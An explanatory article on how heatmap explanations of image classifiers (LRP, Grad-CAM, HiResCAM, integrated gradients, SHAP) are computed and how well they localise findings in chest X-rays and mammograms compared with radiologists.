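# Heatmap explanations of image classifiers in medical imaging and security video

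## How heatmap explanations are made and what they can claim

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a number for each label it has learned, such as "pneumonia" or "pistol". A heatmap explanation is a coloured overlay on the picture that shows a score for each region's contribution to one of those numbers. Papers also call it a saliency map or an attribution map. An attribution is the share of the output that a method assigns to one part of the input.

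Researchers developed most of the common heatmap methods between 2013 and 2017, mainly on photographs of animals, vehicles and rooms. Developers now offer the same overlays beside diagnoses from medical scans and alarms from security cameras, so that a radiologist or a guard can check the classifier. Whether an overlay is adequate for that check depends on how a program computes it.

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function, most commonly the rectifier (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, so most of its layers keep a grid that corresponds to places in the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and compares them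 with one another. Both kinds produce a raw score for each class, which a last step converts into a probability.

Most heatmap methods explain a class's raw score rather than its probability. When the class probabilities must sum to one, a higher score for another disease can lower the probability of pneumonia without changing the pneumonia heatmap.

An image classifier's output contains no information about location. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) notes that a yes or no is of limited value to someone who wants to know where something is. A heatmap is an attempt to recover that location from a network trained only on whole-image labels.

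### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues' method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), starts at the output and passes the score back through the network until every pixel has a share, which they call its relevance. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it. One requirement governs the process. Relevance must add up to the same total in every layer:

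score = sum of relevance over the last hidden layer = … = sum of relevance over the pixels

This conservation rule fixes the sum of the pixel relevances but not how that sum is divided among the pixels. Suppose a purely linear classifier reaches a score of 2 by adding +3 from one pixel and −1 from another. Relevances of 3 and −1 add up to 2, but so do 1.5 and 0.5, which are proportional to the size of each contribution and ignore its sign. With the second pair, the heatmap would show the opposing pixel as support. Bach and colleagues gave a similar counterexample. They defined LRP as a set of constraints, which different algorithms can meet with different results.

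Their basic rule copies the proportions of the forward calculation. When the network runs, a unit *i* with activation a_i sends the amount a_i·w_ik to unit *k* along a connection of weight w_ik. On the way back, *i* receives the same fraction of the relevance R_k:

relevance passed from *k* to *i* = R_k × a_i·w_ik / (sum of a_h·w_hk over all units *h* that feed *k*)

If we ignore biases, the fractions add up to 1, so unit k passes all of its relevance R_k to the layer below. The relevance of a unit that feeds several others is the sum of the shares it receives from them. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer.

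A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to see the rule at work. Let the inputs be x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and let

h1 = relu(1·x1 + 0.5·x2) = 2

h2 = relu(−x1 + x2) = 1

output = h1 + 2·h2 = 4

Hidden units h1 and h2 each contributed 2 to the output of 4, so each has a relevance of 2. Unit h1 received 1 from x1 and 1 from x2, so its relevance splits evenly, with 1 going to each input. Unit h2 received −1 from x1 and 2 from x2, which sum to 1. Dividing each contribution by that sum gives fractions of −1 and 2, and multiplying these by h2's relevance gives −2 for x1 and 4 for x2. In total, x1 gets 1 − 2 = −1 and x2 gets 1 + 4 = 5. These add up to the output of 4, as they should.

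Bach and colleagues also introduced a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the rule multiplies each unit's share of the positive contributions by α, subtracts its share of the negative ones multiplied by β, and requires α − β = 1. When α = 1, β is 0 and the negative contributions drop out. In the example, h1 still passes 1 to each input, but all of h2's relevance goes to x2, which made the only positive contribution to h2. x1 ends up with 1 and x2 with 3, which also add up to 4.

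For the same prediction, x1 therefore counts as opposing evidence in one explanation and as support in the other. If x1 were a patch of lung, one overlay would colour it blue and the other red. Setting x1 to zero raises the output from 4 to 5, which supports the negative sign if the question is whether the patch helped the score. The positive-only figure shows that x1 contributed positively to h1 but omits that it also reduced h2.

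There is still a practical reason to depart from the basic rule: it divides by a sum that may be close to zero. If x2 in the example is changed to 1.01, unit h2 has an activation of only 0.01 and a relevance of 0.02, but the basic rule assigns −2 to x1 and +2.02 to x2. Across a large network, such cancelling pairs show up as speckle. In *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) trained a small network to about 91% accuracy on handwritten digits over uneven grey backgrounds, and found that the basic rule picked out pixels of little relevance to the digit. A common remedy adds a small constant ε to the denominator. With ε = 0.01, the two shares shrink to −1 and +1.01, but they now add up to only half of the 0.02, so relevance is no longer exactly conserved. Nyiri and Gibaru object that someone has to tune or mix the remedies for each dataset.

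It is common to mix LRP rules within one network. The pathology study *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the ε rule with ε = 1 for the final layer and the α–β rule for the convolutional layers below. The heatmap's resolution can also be chosen. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2016) stopped the detailed division of relevance at a chosen layer and spread the relevance evenly over the pixels beneath it. Depending on the layer chosen, the same prediction yields a fine map of edges or a coarse map of general regions. A description of an LRP heatmap is therefore incomplete unless it includes the rules, the constants and the cut-off layer.

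*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proves that, in networks built from piecewise-linear units such as rectifiers, with biases included, LRP's basic rule reduces to the gradient multiplied by the input. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input. In the example, the slopes are −1 and 2.5, and multiplying them by the inputs 1 and 2 gives −1 and 5 again. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed that LRP can assign different attributions to two networks that compute the same function with different internal wiring. This is a reason for concern if a reader only wants to know how the output depends on the image.

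Vision transformers need adapted propagation rules because the standard ones often fail on transformers, as the benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports. The weights a transformer uses to combine patches depend on the image, as does the rescaling inside each layer, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains that both break conservation. One family of adapted rules holds these quantities fixed during the backward pass. Another, AttnLRP, also propagates relevance through the calculation that produces the patch weights.

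### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Where LRP goes all the way down to the pixels, the class activation map stops at the last convolutional layer. That layer holds a stack of feature maps, each a small grid recording where in the image some visual pattern occurs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, considered networks that average each feature map over its grid and then feed the averages into a single linear layer. Write A_k(p) for feature map *k* at grid position *p*, w_k for its weight in the class, b for the bias and Z for the number of grid positions. Then

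score = b + sum over k of w_k × (1/Z) × sum over p of A_k(p)

The order of the two sums does not matter, so one can add up the feature maps first. Define M(p) as the sum over *k* of w_k·A_k(p). This is the class activation map, and

sum over p of M(p) = Z × (score − b)

Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero and left out the constant, so the values in their map add up to the score itself, as they do in LRP.

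The identity fixes the total evidence in the map but not where it lies. For example, a classifier with a 2×2 grid and no bias term might produce a map with rows (4, 0) and (0, 0) for one image and a map with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) for another. Both maps sum to 4, and averaging over the four cells gives both images a score of 1, although a radiologist would read the first map as a single focal lesion and the second as diffuse disease.

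Not every network ends in this convenient way. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, extended the idea to other convolutional networks by taking the weights from gradients. Grad-CAM computes the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map and averages the slopes over each map. It then uses those averages as weights:

Grad-CAM map = relu(sum over k of α_k·A_k), where α_k is the average slope for feature map *k*

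In a network with average pooling and one linear layer, every slope equals w_k/Z. The weighted sum is then the class activation map up to a constant, and before the rectifier its cells add up to the score minus the bias. The rectifier sets negative cells to zero, which removes the evidence against the class. For example, a map with rows (6, −2) and (0, 0) sums to 4, but the displayed map shows only the cell of 6.

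Before a clinician sees this grid, software stretches it smoothly over the image and normally rescales its values to run from 0 to 1. The networks in the original work gave a grid of 14×14 cells, so each cell covers about half a percent of the image, but its value depends on a wider area of the input. Because each map is rescaled separately, the hottest region for a class the network barely favours looks as hot as the hottest region for a near-certain diagnosis.

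Grad-CAM has a more serious weakness in networks without the average-pooling design. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) traces it to the averaging of slopes. Suppose a network has one 2×2 feature map with rows (2, 2) and (0, 0), and its final layer weights the positions with rows (3, −1) and (0, 0). The score is 3×2 − 1×2 = 4, so the top left cell adds 6 and the top right cell subtracts 2. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to 0.5 and returns rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), which makes the cell that lowered the score as bright as the cell that raised it. HiResCAM instead multiplies each cell by its own slope, here its weight, and returns 6 and −2 for the top cells. Draelos and Carin proved that this method exactly matches the calculation of the score for networks that end in one fully connected layer.

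In chest CT examples where a network had predicted two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM marked the lung fields, while Grad-CAM marked the body wall and heart for the same network and scan. These examples were selected as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often Grad-CAM makes this error. The error doesn't occur with standard ResNet and DenseNet designs, which end in average pooling, because the class activation map, Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer and HiResCAM are then identical. Readers therefore need to know how a network ends to interpret its Grad-CAM figures.

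### Gradients, occlusion, LIME and SHAP

The remaining methods in common use take less explaining.

A plain gradient map, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced for image networks, colours each pixel by how strongly a tiny change in it would change the class score. This is different from how much the pixel contributed to the score. Samek and colleagues give the example of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. A gradient map can highlight the flowers because changing them could reveal more of the rooster, even though the flowers are not evidence of a rooster.

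Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the slope of the network's output with respect to each pixel along a straight path from a neutral baseline image to the real one, then multiplies it by the pixel's difference between the two images. The resulting scores add up to the change in output between baseline and image. The method avoids a problem with plain gradients, which fall to zero wherever the output has levelled off, even if the input brought it to that level. The usual baseline for photographs is a black image, so a pixel that is already black scores zero however the network uses it. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where black often means air, which may be the finding.

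Occlusion covers part of the image and records the change in the classifier's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes the simplest version, in which a grey square slides across the image.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), runs the classifier on many altered copies of one input and fits a simple model to the outputs. The simple model's weights are the explanation for that input.

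*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which gives each feature an additive importance value for one prediction. The method draws on the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in the output when a feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features.

The small network from the LRP example shows how far these recipes can part company. With zero as the baseline, the scores for the same prediction are:

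| Method | x1 | x2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, basic rule | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient | −1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| Occlusion (set to zero) | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Shapley value | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The arithmetic in the table is correct. The Shapley value of x1 is zero because x1 adds 1 to the output when it enters first and subtracts 1 when it enters second. The network still depends on x1, since at this input a small rise in x1 lowers the output by the same amount.

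*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. Its theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which SHAP and integrated gradients have. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a baseline, and in a model that sums separate functions of its features, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, such a method can do no better than random guessing at whether the output responds to a small change in a feature. This is because the attributions depend on how the network behaves all the way from the image to the baseline, and networks that behave identically near the image can behave in any way farther from it.

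The theorem concerns the worst case over all networks in the class, so these methods may still work on particular networks, though Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. One question they consider is whether a watermark on an X-ray changes the predicted probability of disease. To answer it, they recommend a simpler method than attribution, which is to change the watermark many times and observe the output.

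### The first test on photographs

Until 2015, people judged heatmaps mostly by eye. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) proposed a measurement that became the model for many later tests. It involves damaging the image region by region, starting with those the heatmap ranks hottest, and recording how fast the classifier's score falls. A good ranking should make the score fall quickly.

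The researchers used 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections, ILSVRC2012 (mostly objects), SUN397 (scenes) and MIT Places (scenes). Their program replaced square patches of 9×9 pixels with random values, one at a time, up to 100 patches or 15.7% of the image. They repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. They then averaged the drop in score over all steps and images and compared it with the drop when patches were replaced in random order.

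LRP gave the largest drop on all three collections. Deconvolution, an older technique that runs a network's filters in reverse, came second. Gradient maps came last, and on SUN397 they did worse than the random order. All five researchers had also co-written the original LRP paper, but the procedure does not use relevance conservation, so it does not favour LRP by construction. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a different doubt before most of the later tests appeared, pointing out that a score may drop simply because the network was never trained on images full of random squares.

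Every method's advantage over random order was much smaller on the two scene collections than on the object photographs. Samek and colleagues attributed this to cluttered scenes having evidence almost everywhere, so that choosing the right patch gains less. For scans and camera footage, this finding may matter more than the ranking, because a chest X-ray or a station concourse is closer to a cluttered scene than to a centred photograph of a dog.

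### What changes in scans and footage

The most obvious difference is the size of the target. The object in a typical test photograph fills much of the frame, whereas a lung nodule or a handgun seen from a ceiling camera may be smaller than one cell of a 14×14 grid. When the grid is stretched to fit the image, even a correctly placed hot cell becomes a blob several times as large as its target. In diffuse disease, the finding has no centre, so the brightest point of the map means little.

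Scans also tend to show several findings at once. The chest CT collection that Draelos and Carin used has labels for 83 abnormalities. A heatmap of such a scan is useful only if it changes with the finding it is meant to explain, and some heatmaps do not. Selvaraju and colleagues showed that an early pixel-level method produced nearly the same picture for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph with both. This failure is easy to spot with cats and dogs, but much harder with two lung diseases that occupy overlapping areas.

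Heatmaps are hard to check when there is no agreed right answer to compare them with. People agree on where a dog is in a photograph, but radiologists can disagree about whether a faint opacity is present, let alone where its edge is, and "suspicious behaviour" on a video has no edge at all. Even for photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could separate faults in the network from faults in the attribution method and side effects of altering the image. In a scan, the expert's outline is another possible source of error.

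Image quality varies with the equipment. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 studies of microscope images, reports that gradient-based maps are sensitive to the scanner, the stain and the institution. It also reports that any method that works by covering parts of the image produces distorted scores, because a blanked-out patch is no longer tissue. Low light, heavy compression and motion blur degrade security footage, and a distant person may occupy only a few dozen pixels.

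Finally, errors in medicine do more harm. Samek and colleagues describe a system that used patient records and rated asthma patients with heart problems as less likely than healthy people to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals had watched those patients more closely, but acting on it would have killed people. A doctor who could see the system's reason would recognise the mistake at once. This is the strongest argument for explanations in medicine, but it holds only if the explanation shows the reason the system used.

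### Four separate claims

A person who puts a heatmap beside a diagnosis may be claiming any of four things.

Faithfulness is the claim that the map reflects what the output depends on. Researchers test it by altering the image or the network and checking whether the output and map respond as they should. Localisation is the claim that the bright area matches the place an expert marks as the finding. The usual measures are the hit rate, the share of cases in which the brightest point falls inside the expert's outline, and intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by their combined area. Plausibility is the claim that the map looks reasonable to a knowledgeable person. The framework *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) gives the example of a pneumonia map that highlights the parts of the lungs where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. Usefulness is the claim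 that people make better decisions with the map than without it.

The definitions of these terms are not settled. That same framework scores plausibility partly by IoU, which makes it nearly the same as localisation. But a plausible heatmap can still mark the wrong place. When a patient has pneumonia in the left lung, a heatmap that highlights the base of the right lung looks plausible to anyone who has not yet found the disease.

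A faithful map can score poorly on localisation when a network relies on something other than the object. Draelos and Carin give the example of a network that recognises trains by their tracks. A faithful map highlights the tracks, so it overlaps poorly with the train. They conclude that IoU should never be used to test whether an explanation is correct. In their experiments, a less faithful method also scored better on localisation. They asked 42 online workers to compare 250 pairs of maps from a network for which HiResCAM provably matches the score calculation and Grad-CAM does not. For most kinds of object, the workers judged the Grad-CAM maps to be more focused on the object, and Grad-CAM's average IoU was slightly higher, at 31.8% against 29.1%. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes a clinical version of the problem in breast MRI, where a map may sit convincingly on a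 lesion even though altering that region barely changes the prediction.

In a brain MRI experiment, localisation improved without a consistent gain in faithfulness. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a network to distinguish three kinds of tumour on 3,064 image slices from 233 patients. They then trained a second version with an added incentive for its Grad-CAM maps to move with the image when the program flipped or cropped it. The hit rate rose from 27% to 36%, and the share of the map's total brightness inside the tumour rose from 11% to 18%. Of three faithfulness tests, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The study shows that the two properties can diverge, but not how often, because it used a single dataset, network design and random seed.

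Both versions of the network in that experiment classified pituitary tumours with more than 94% accuracy, yet the brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in only 7% of cases for the ordinary network and 13% for the modified one. The maps may be inaccurate, or they may accurately show that the network does not need the tumour to classify the image. The second explanation is plausible because earlier work on the same images had shown that the type of tumour can be predicted from parts of the picture outside it, including cues from anatomy and from the way someone had chosen the slices. Akter and colleagues leave open which explanation is right, and no localisation score could settle the question.

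Innani and colleagues make the same distinction for pathology in different terms. They ask whether a highlighted region influences the prediction and whether it makes sense to a pathologist, and they hold that clinical trust requires both.

How useful a heatmap is depends on who is using it and what they have to decide. Early user studies were encouraging, but they tested whether people could pick the better of two networks, which is an engineer's decision. Selvaraju and colleagues found that a sharpened variant of Grad-CAM helped untrained users do this even when both networks made the same predictions, and *Why Should I Trust You?* reports a similar success with LIME. A radiologist has to decide about one patient, and a faithful map may add nothing if they have already seen the lesion. A map that highlights a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray doesn't help anyone find disease,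 but it is very valuable to the person deciding whether to install the system.

Some clinicians doubt that a map is necessary. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology, which rated explainability in AI-based biomarkers as "recommended" and only ground truth, performance and generalisability as "essential". The reasoning behind this ranking is that good clinical trials can justify using a reproducible tool without explaining every prediction.

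## Chest X-rays: heatmaps against radiologists' outlines

Localisation is the easiest of the four claims to test on scans, because the test needs only a heatmap and an expert's outline of the finding. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) ran this test in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They trained networks on CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. The collection has labels for whole images but no outlines. They then tested the heatmaps on 668 separate X-rays from 500 patients.

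Two radiologists with 18 and 27 years of experience outlined every finding in the test images, and their outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. Their agreement with the reference is the human benchmark. A heatmap's score is hard to interpret without this benchmark, because radiologists also disagree about where a finding begins and ends. The team released outlines for a further 234 X-rays as a dataset called CheXlocalize.

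The test covered ten findings: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), oedema, lung lesions, lung opacity, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), an enlarged heart, an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the structures around it) and support devices such as pacemakers and tubes. Saporta and colleagues left out pneumonia because a radiologist cannot diagnose it from the image alone.

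They compared seven heatmap methods: LRP, integrated gradients, occlusion, Grad-CAM, two relatives of Grad-CAM (Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM), and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a neutral input. They ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on all three network designs (DenseNet121, ResNet152 and Inception-v4), and the other four methods only on DenseNet121.

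Grad-CAM on DenseNet121 generally localised best, so the researchers compared that pairing with radiologists. DenseNet121 ends in average pooling, so the averaging error that Draelos and Carin found in Grad-CAM does not occur here.

### How far the heatmaps fell short

On average, Grad-CAM's IoU was 26.6% lower than the radiologists' in relative terms (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%), and its hit rate was 29.4% lower, also in relative terms (15.0% to 43.2%). IoU was significantly lower for five of the ten findings, and hit rate for seven.

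The study's design favored both the radiologists and the heatmaps. The radiologists knew which findings were present and only had to locate them. The heatmaps were averaged over many trained networks, and the main comparison included only X-rays on which the network had detected the finding. When Saporta and colleagues used a single network instead, IoU fell for all ten findings and hit rate fell for six. When they included missed findings and false alarms, the heatmaps' IoU was significantly below the benchmark for seven findings instead of five.

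Lung lesions showed the largest gap, with a heatmap IoU 76.2% lower than the radiologists' and a hit rate 65.9% lower. The results for support devices are more surprising because the network detected them with an AUROC of 0.969, which is the chance that it scores a random X-ray with a device above a random one without. The heatmap's brightest point fell on a device only 35.7% of the time, while radiologists hit the devices more than 90% of the time. The heatmaps' average IoU for devices was 0.163.

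Grad-CAM beat the radiologists' IoU on atelectasis and consolidation, by 56.1% for consolidation. It did not significantly beat their hit rate on any finding. The consolidation result is partly due to a weak benchmark, since the radiologists' hit rate for that finding is only 51.0%, as reproduced in *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026). When two groups of experts disagree that much about a hazy area, a broad heatmap region may match one group's outline better than the other group's outline does.

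### What a hit and an overlap reward

To calculate IoU, a program must first turn the heatmap into a region by choosing a brightness cut-off. Saporta and colleagues used a standard automatic method for separating bright pixels from dark ones. They reached the same conclusions with a second set of cut-offs tuned on other X-rays.

In one of their examples, a heatmap for pleural effusion counts as a hit even though its IoU is only 0.078. An oversized blob can easily produce an overlap that low. Suppose the effusion covers 4% of the image, the blob covers 30%, and they share 2.5%. The IoU is then 2.5 / (4 + 30 − 2.5), or about 0.08. The heatmap still counts as a hit if its brightest point lies in the shared part.

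Their opposite example, of an enlarged cardiomediastinum, has an IoU of 0.682 but counts as a miss. The outline is a benchmark radiologist's, although the caption attributes the misplaced point to a heatmap. That IoU is high for this task, since the radiologists' best average for any finding was 0.720, for an enlarged heart.

IoU therefore depends on matching the whole extent of a finding, so a reader who draws a fuzzy boundary slightly differently scores lower. Hit rate depends on only one point in the heatmap. Large findings are easier to hit, because a random point lands inside an outline that covers a fifth of the image 20% of the time. Saporta and colleagues recommend reporting both measures.

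### Small, scattered and irregular findings

The team inspected the heatmaps with a radiologist and saw coarse blobs that were larger than the experts' outlines and often crossed anatomical boundaries. If an X-ray showed several separate areas of disease, the heatmap often merged them into one.

The researchers suspect that Grad-CAM's 14×14 grid is too coarse. On an image about 2000 pixels wide, each cell is roughly 143 pixels across, or 2.5 cm on a standard 35 cm film, while a catheter is a few millimetres wide.

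To measure the effect, they recorded the number of separate areas, size, elongation and "irrectangularity" of each correctly detected finding. The last two are calculated from the smallest rectangle that encloses the finding. Elongation is the rectangle's long side divided by its short side, and irrectangularity is the fraction of the rectangle that the finding leaves empty. A compact nodule has an elongation close to 1, while a tube's is much higher.

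The heatmaps' IoU and hit rate were higher for larger findings and lower for more elongated or irregular ones. The number of separate areas had no clear effect on these scores, but the gap in hit rate between heatmaps and radiologists widened as the number grew. Each calculation used only one property, so the effects may overlap. For example, a catheter is both thin and small, so this analysis cannot show which property caused a heatmap to miss it.

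IoU also rose with the network's confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.285 across all findings and 0.690 for pleural effusion. Saporta and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use when the network makes a confident positive prediction. But part of this correlation may come from the way they ran the analysis. On the full test set, the program blanked any heatmap whose predicted probability fell below a cut-off, which set the IoU of the least confident predictions to zero.

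### The map or the model

As with the brain tumour maps of Akter and colleagues, a low localisation score could be due to the heatmap method or the network, and comparing the heatmaps with radiologists' outlines cannot establish which. Saporta and colleagues describe a "nightmare scenario" in which someone rejects a sound network because of a bad heatmap.

A high score against radiologists' outlines does not necessarily mean that a heatmap shows what the network used, either. Wienholt and colleagues imagine a network that detects fractures only by reading a marker that always accompanies them in the dataset. A faithful heatmap would highlight the marker, so it would score lower than one that highlights bones at random and sometimes includes a fracture.

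Their paper also gives a real example, in which a network wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax and all four heatmap methods they tried marked a chest tube. Doctors insert such tubes to treat pneumothorax, so a tube is a good predictor of the label. These heatmaps would score poorly in any comparison with outlines, yet they probably show why the network made the mistake.

Radiologists mark an enlarged heart by outlining the whole heart, but a network that detects the enlargement from the heart's width may need only its edges. The brightest point of a heatmap can therefore fall a few pixels outside the outline even when the heatmap correctly shows what the network used.

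Whatever the cause, a misplaced heatmap misleads a radiologist who takes the bright area to be the location of the disease. Saporta and colleagues conclude that heatmaps are not yet reliable enough to validate a model's individual clinical decisions. They add that many of the large vendors of chest X-ray software already use localisation methods to display findings.

### Mammograms, larger networks and artificial lesions

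Heatmaps did no better on mammograms. In *Quantitative evaluation of Saliency-Based Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) methods*, Cerekci, Alis and colleagues (2024) trained a network on images from 2,244 women and tested it on images from 748 others. Half of the women in the study had breast cancer. Three radiologists worked together to draw boxes around the cancers, using the pathology reports. The network detected 69% of the cancers and had an overall accuracy of 80%.

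The hit rate was 41% for Grad-CAM, 35% for Eigen-CAM and 30% for Grad-CAM++. The scoring was lenient, since a box includes tissue that an outline would exclude, and a point within 15 pixels of the box also counted as a hit. Restricting the test to cancers the network had detected raised no method's score by more than about one percentage point, so missed diagnoses do not explain the missed locations. The study had no human benchmark. Cerekci and colleagues point out that Arun and colleagues had earlier found that chest X-ray heatmaps localised worse than a simple average of the dataset's boxes.

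In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether larger networks produce better heatmaps. They used 11 networks, five heatmap methods and three datasets: chest X-rays with COVID-19, chest X-rays with pneumothorax, and photographs of pets. They made 90 comparisons between smaller and larger networks of the same family. The largest network localised significantly better than the rest in 11 (12%). In 31, the differences were significant but a smaller network matched or beat the largest, and in 48 there was no significant difference.

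Half of these comparisons used a measure that stayed close to its random baseline for most methods, so it could hardly have detected a benefit of size. The other measure is more informative. If the outline contains K pixels, it takes the K highest-scoring pixels in the heatmap and counts the fraction that fall inside. A random ranking would on average score the fraction of the image that the outline covers, which gives a baseline for the published scores:

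| Images | Average fraction inside the outline | Scores across all networks and methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.293 to 0.458 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.195 to 0.377 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.014 | 0.009 to 0.033 |

Every network classified the COVID-19 images with an AUROC of at least 0.98, yet some of the heatmaps were barely better than random. For pneumothorax, AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.87 and localisation scores were close to zero. Cedro and Chlebus suspect that the networks relied on cues outside the outlines, but they also note that when targets are this small, a slight error becomes a complete miss. Their largest network had 303 million parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and much larger models could behave differently.

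Since expert outlines are expensive, some researchers test heatmaps on artificial lesions whose exact positions they know. *Pathology Transport* (Kumar, 2026) shows that this can be misleading. Kumar added soft bright spots to X-rays of normal lungs and tried to find them with two methods that need no classifier. The main one, a generative model, converts a pneumonia X-ray into a normal one and shows what it changed. Its hit rate on the artificial spots was 17%, compared with 14% for a random map.

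The second method was an autoencoder, a network that Kumar trained to reproduce healthy lungs. Its heatmap shows where the reproduction fails. At a resolution of 128×128 pixels, the heatmap hit 52% of the artificial spots. On 80 real pneumonia X-rays with radiologists' boxes, it hit 11%, compared with 18% for a random map and 30% for Grad-CAM. The autoencoder therefore did no better than chance, but the difference between about 9 hits and 14 is too small to show clearly that it did worse. The largest reproduction errors came from ordinary variation in the ribs, diaphragm and central chest.

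Neither of Kumar's methods explains a classifier's decision, so the result mainly shows a problem with testing on artificial lesions. At the same resolution, Grad-CAM was the only method that beat chance on real disease, but it failed to find the artificial lesions, so anyone choosing a method by that test would have rejected it.

### Networks that explain themselves

Some researchers, including Wienholt and colleagues, agree with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that explanations added after training are unreliable and that developers should instead use models whose workings people can inspect directly.

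Their own network, MedicalPatchNet, divides an X-ray of 512×512 pixels into 64 square patches. The same classifier scores each patch without access to the others, and the final score is the plain average:

score = (1/64) × sum of the 64 patch scores

A standard function then converts the score into a probability. For example, if four patches score 32 each and the rest score zero, the average is 2 and the probability is 88%. Each of the four patches contributed exactly 0.5 to the score, and the rest of the image contributed nothing. The heatmap displays the patch scores.

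This restriction reduced accuracy only slightly. Across the ten CheXlocalize findings, MedicalPatchNet had an average AUROC of 0.907, against 0.908 for an ordinary network of the same design (EfficientNetV2-S). Across all 14 CheXpert labels, the figures were 0.902 and 0.911, with the largest drop on pneumonia. The team also trained two other self-explaining networks, which classify by comparing parts of an image with learned examples. One stayed close to chance, and the other gave meaningful predictions for only a few labels.

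The table shows hit rates in percent. The scaled version of MedicalPatchNet multiplies the patch scores by the predicted probability.

| Finding | Radiologists | Grad-CAM | MedicalPatchNet, raw | MedicalPatchNet, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 100.0 | 19.5 | 79.4 | 49.8 |
| Enlarged heart | 97.2 | 37.6 | 26.9 | 46.4 |
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 95.7 | 39.2 | 32.0 | 41.9 |
| Support devices | 93.3 | 27.2 | 66.8 | 40.9 |
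| Atelectasis | 87.0 | 40.6 | 38.9 | 49.0 |
| Lung lesion | 85.0 | 21.6 | 56.4 | 28.1 |
| Oedema | 76.9 | 65.0 | 60.1 | 64.8 |
| Pleural effusion | 71.8 | 30.8 | 37.2 | 46.6 |
| Lung opacity | 55.9 | 42.4 | 39.5 | 49.3 |
| Consolidation | 51.0 | 51.6 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| Mean | 81.4 | 37.6 | 48.5 | 47.1 |

The raw version had the best average of the automatic methods, but beat Grad-CAM on only four findings. Most of its advantage comes from pneumothorax, support devices and lung lesions. The pneumothorax estimate is based on so few cases that its confidence interval runs from 50% to 100%. The scaled version beat Grad-CAM on nine findings out of ten.

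Grad-CAM also performed worse here than in the original benchmark, where its hit rate was 29.4% lower than the radiologists' 81.4%, or roughly 57%. That is higher than the hit rate of either version of MedicalPatchNet. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Saporta and colleagues averaged many networks and counted only detected findings, but the gain over Grad-CAM may depend on which network Grad-CAM is explaining. For correctly detected findings, MedicalPatchNet's raw maps also had a lower IoU than Grad-CAM's (0.164 against 0.227).

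By Wienholt and colleagues' own argument, none of these scores measures the intended advantage of their design, which is that the patch scores account exactly for the output, wherever they fall on the image. That account is coarse because it does not show what within a patch mattered. The smoother heatmaps that the team makes by averaging over shifted copies of the image no longer account exactly for the original prediction. The design also cannot combine evidence from distant places, such as an enlarged heart and changes in both lungs. If the network responds to something that affects the whole image, such as a manufacturer's processing, the heatmap is nearly uniform and does not reveal the cause.

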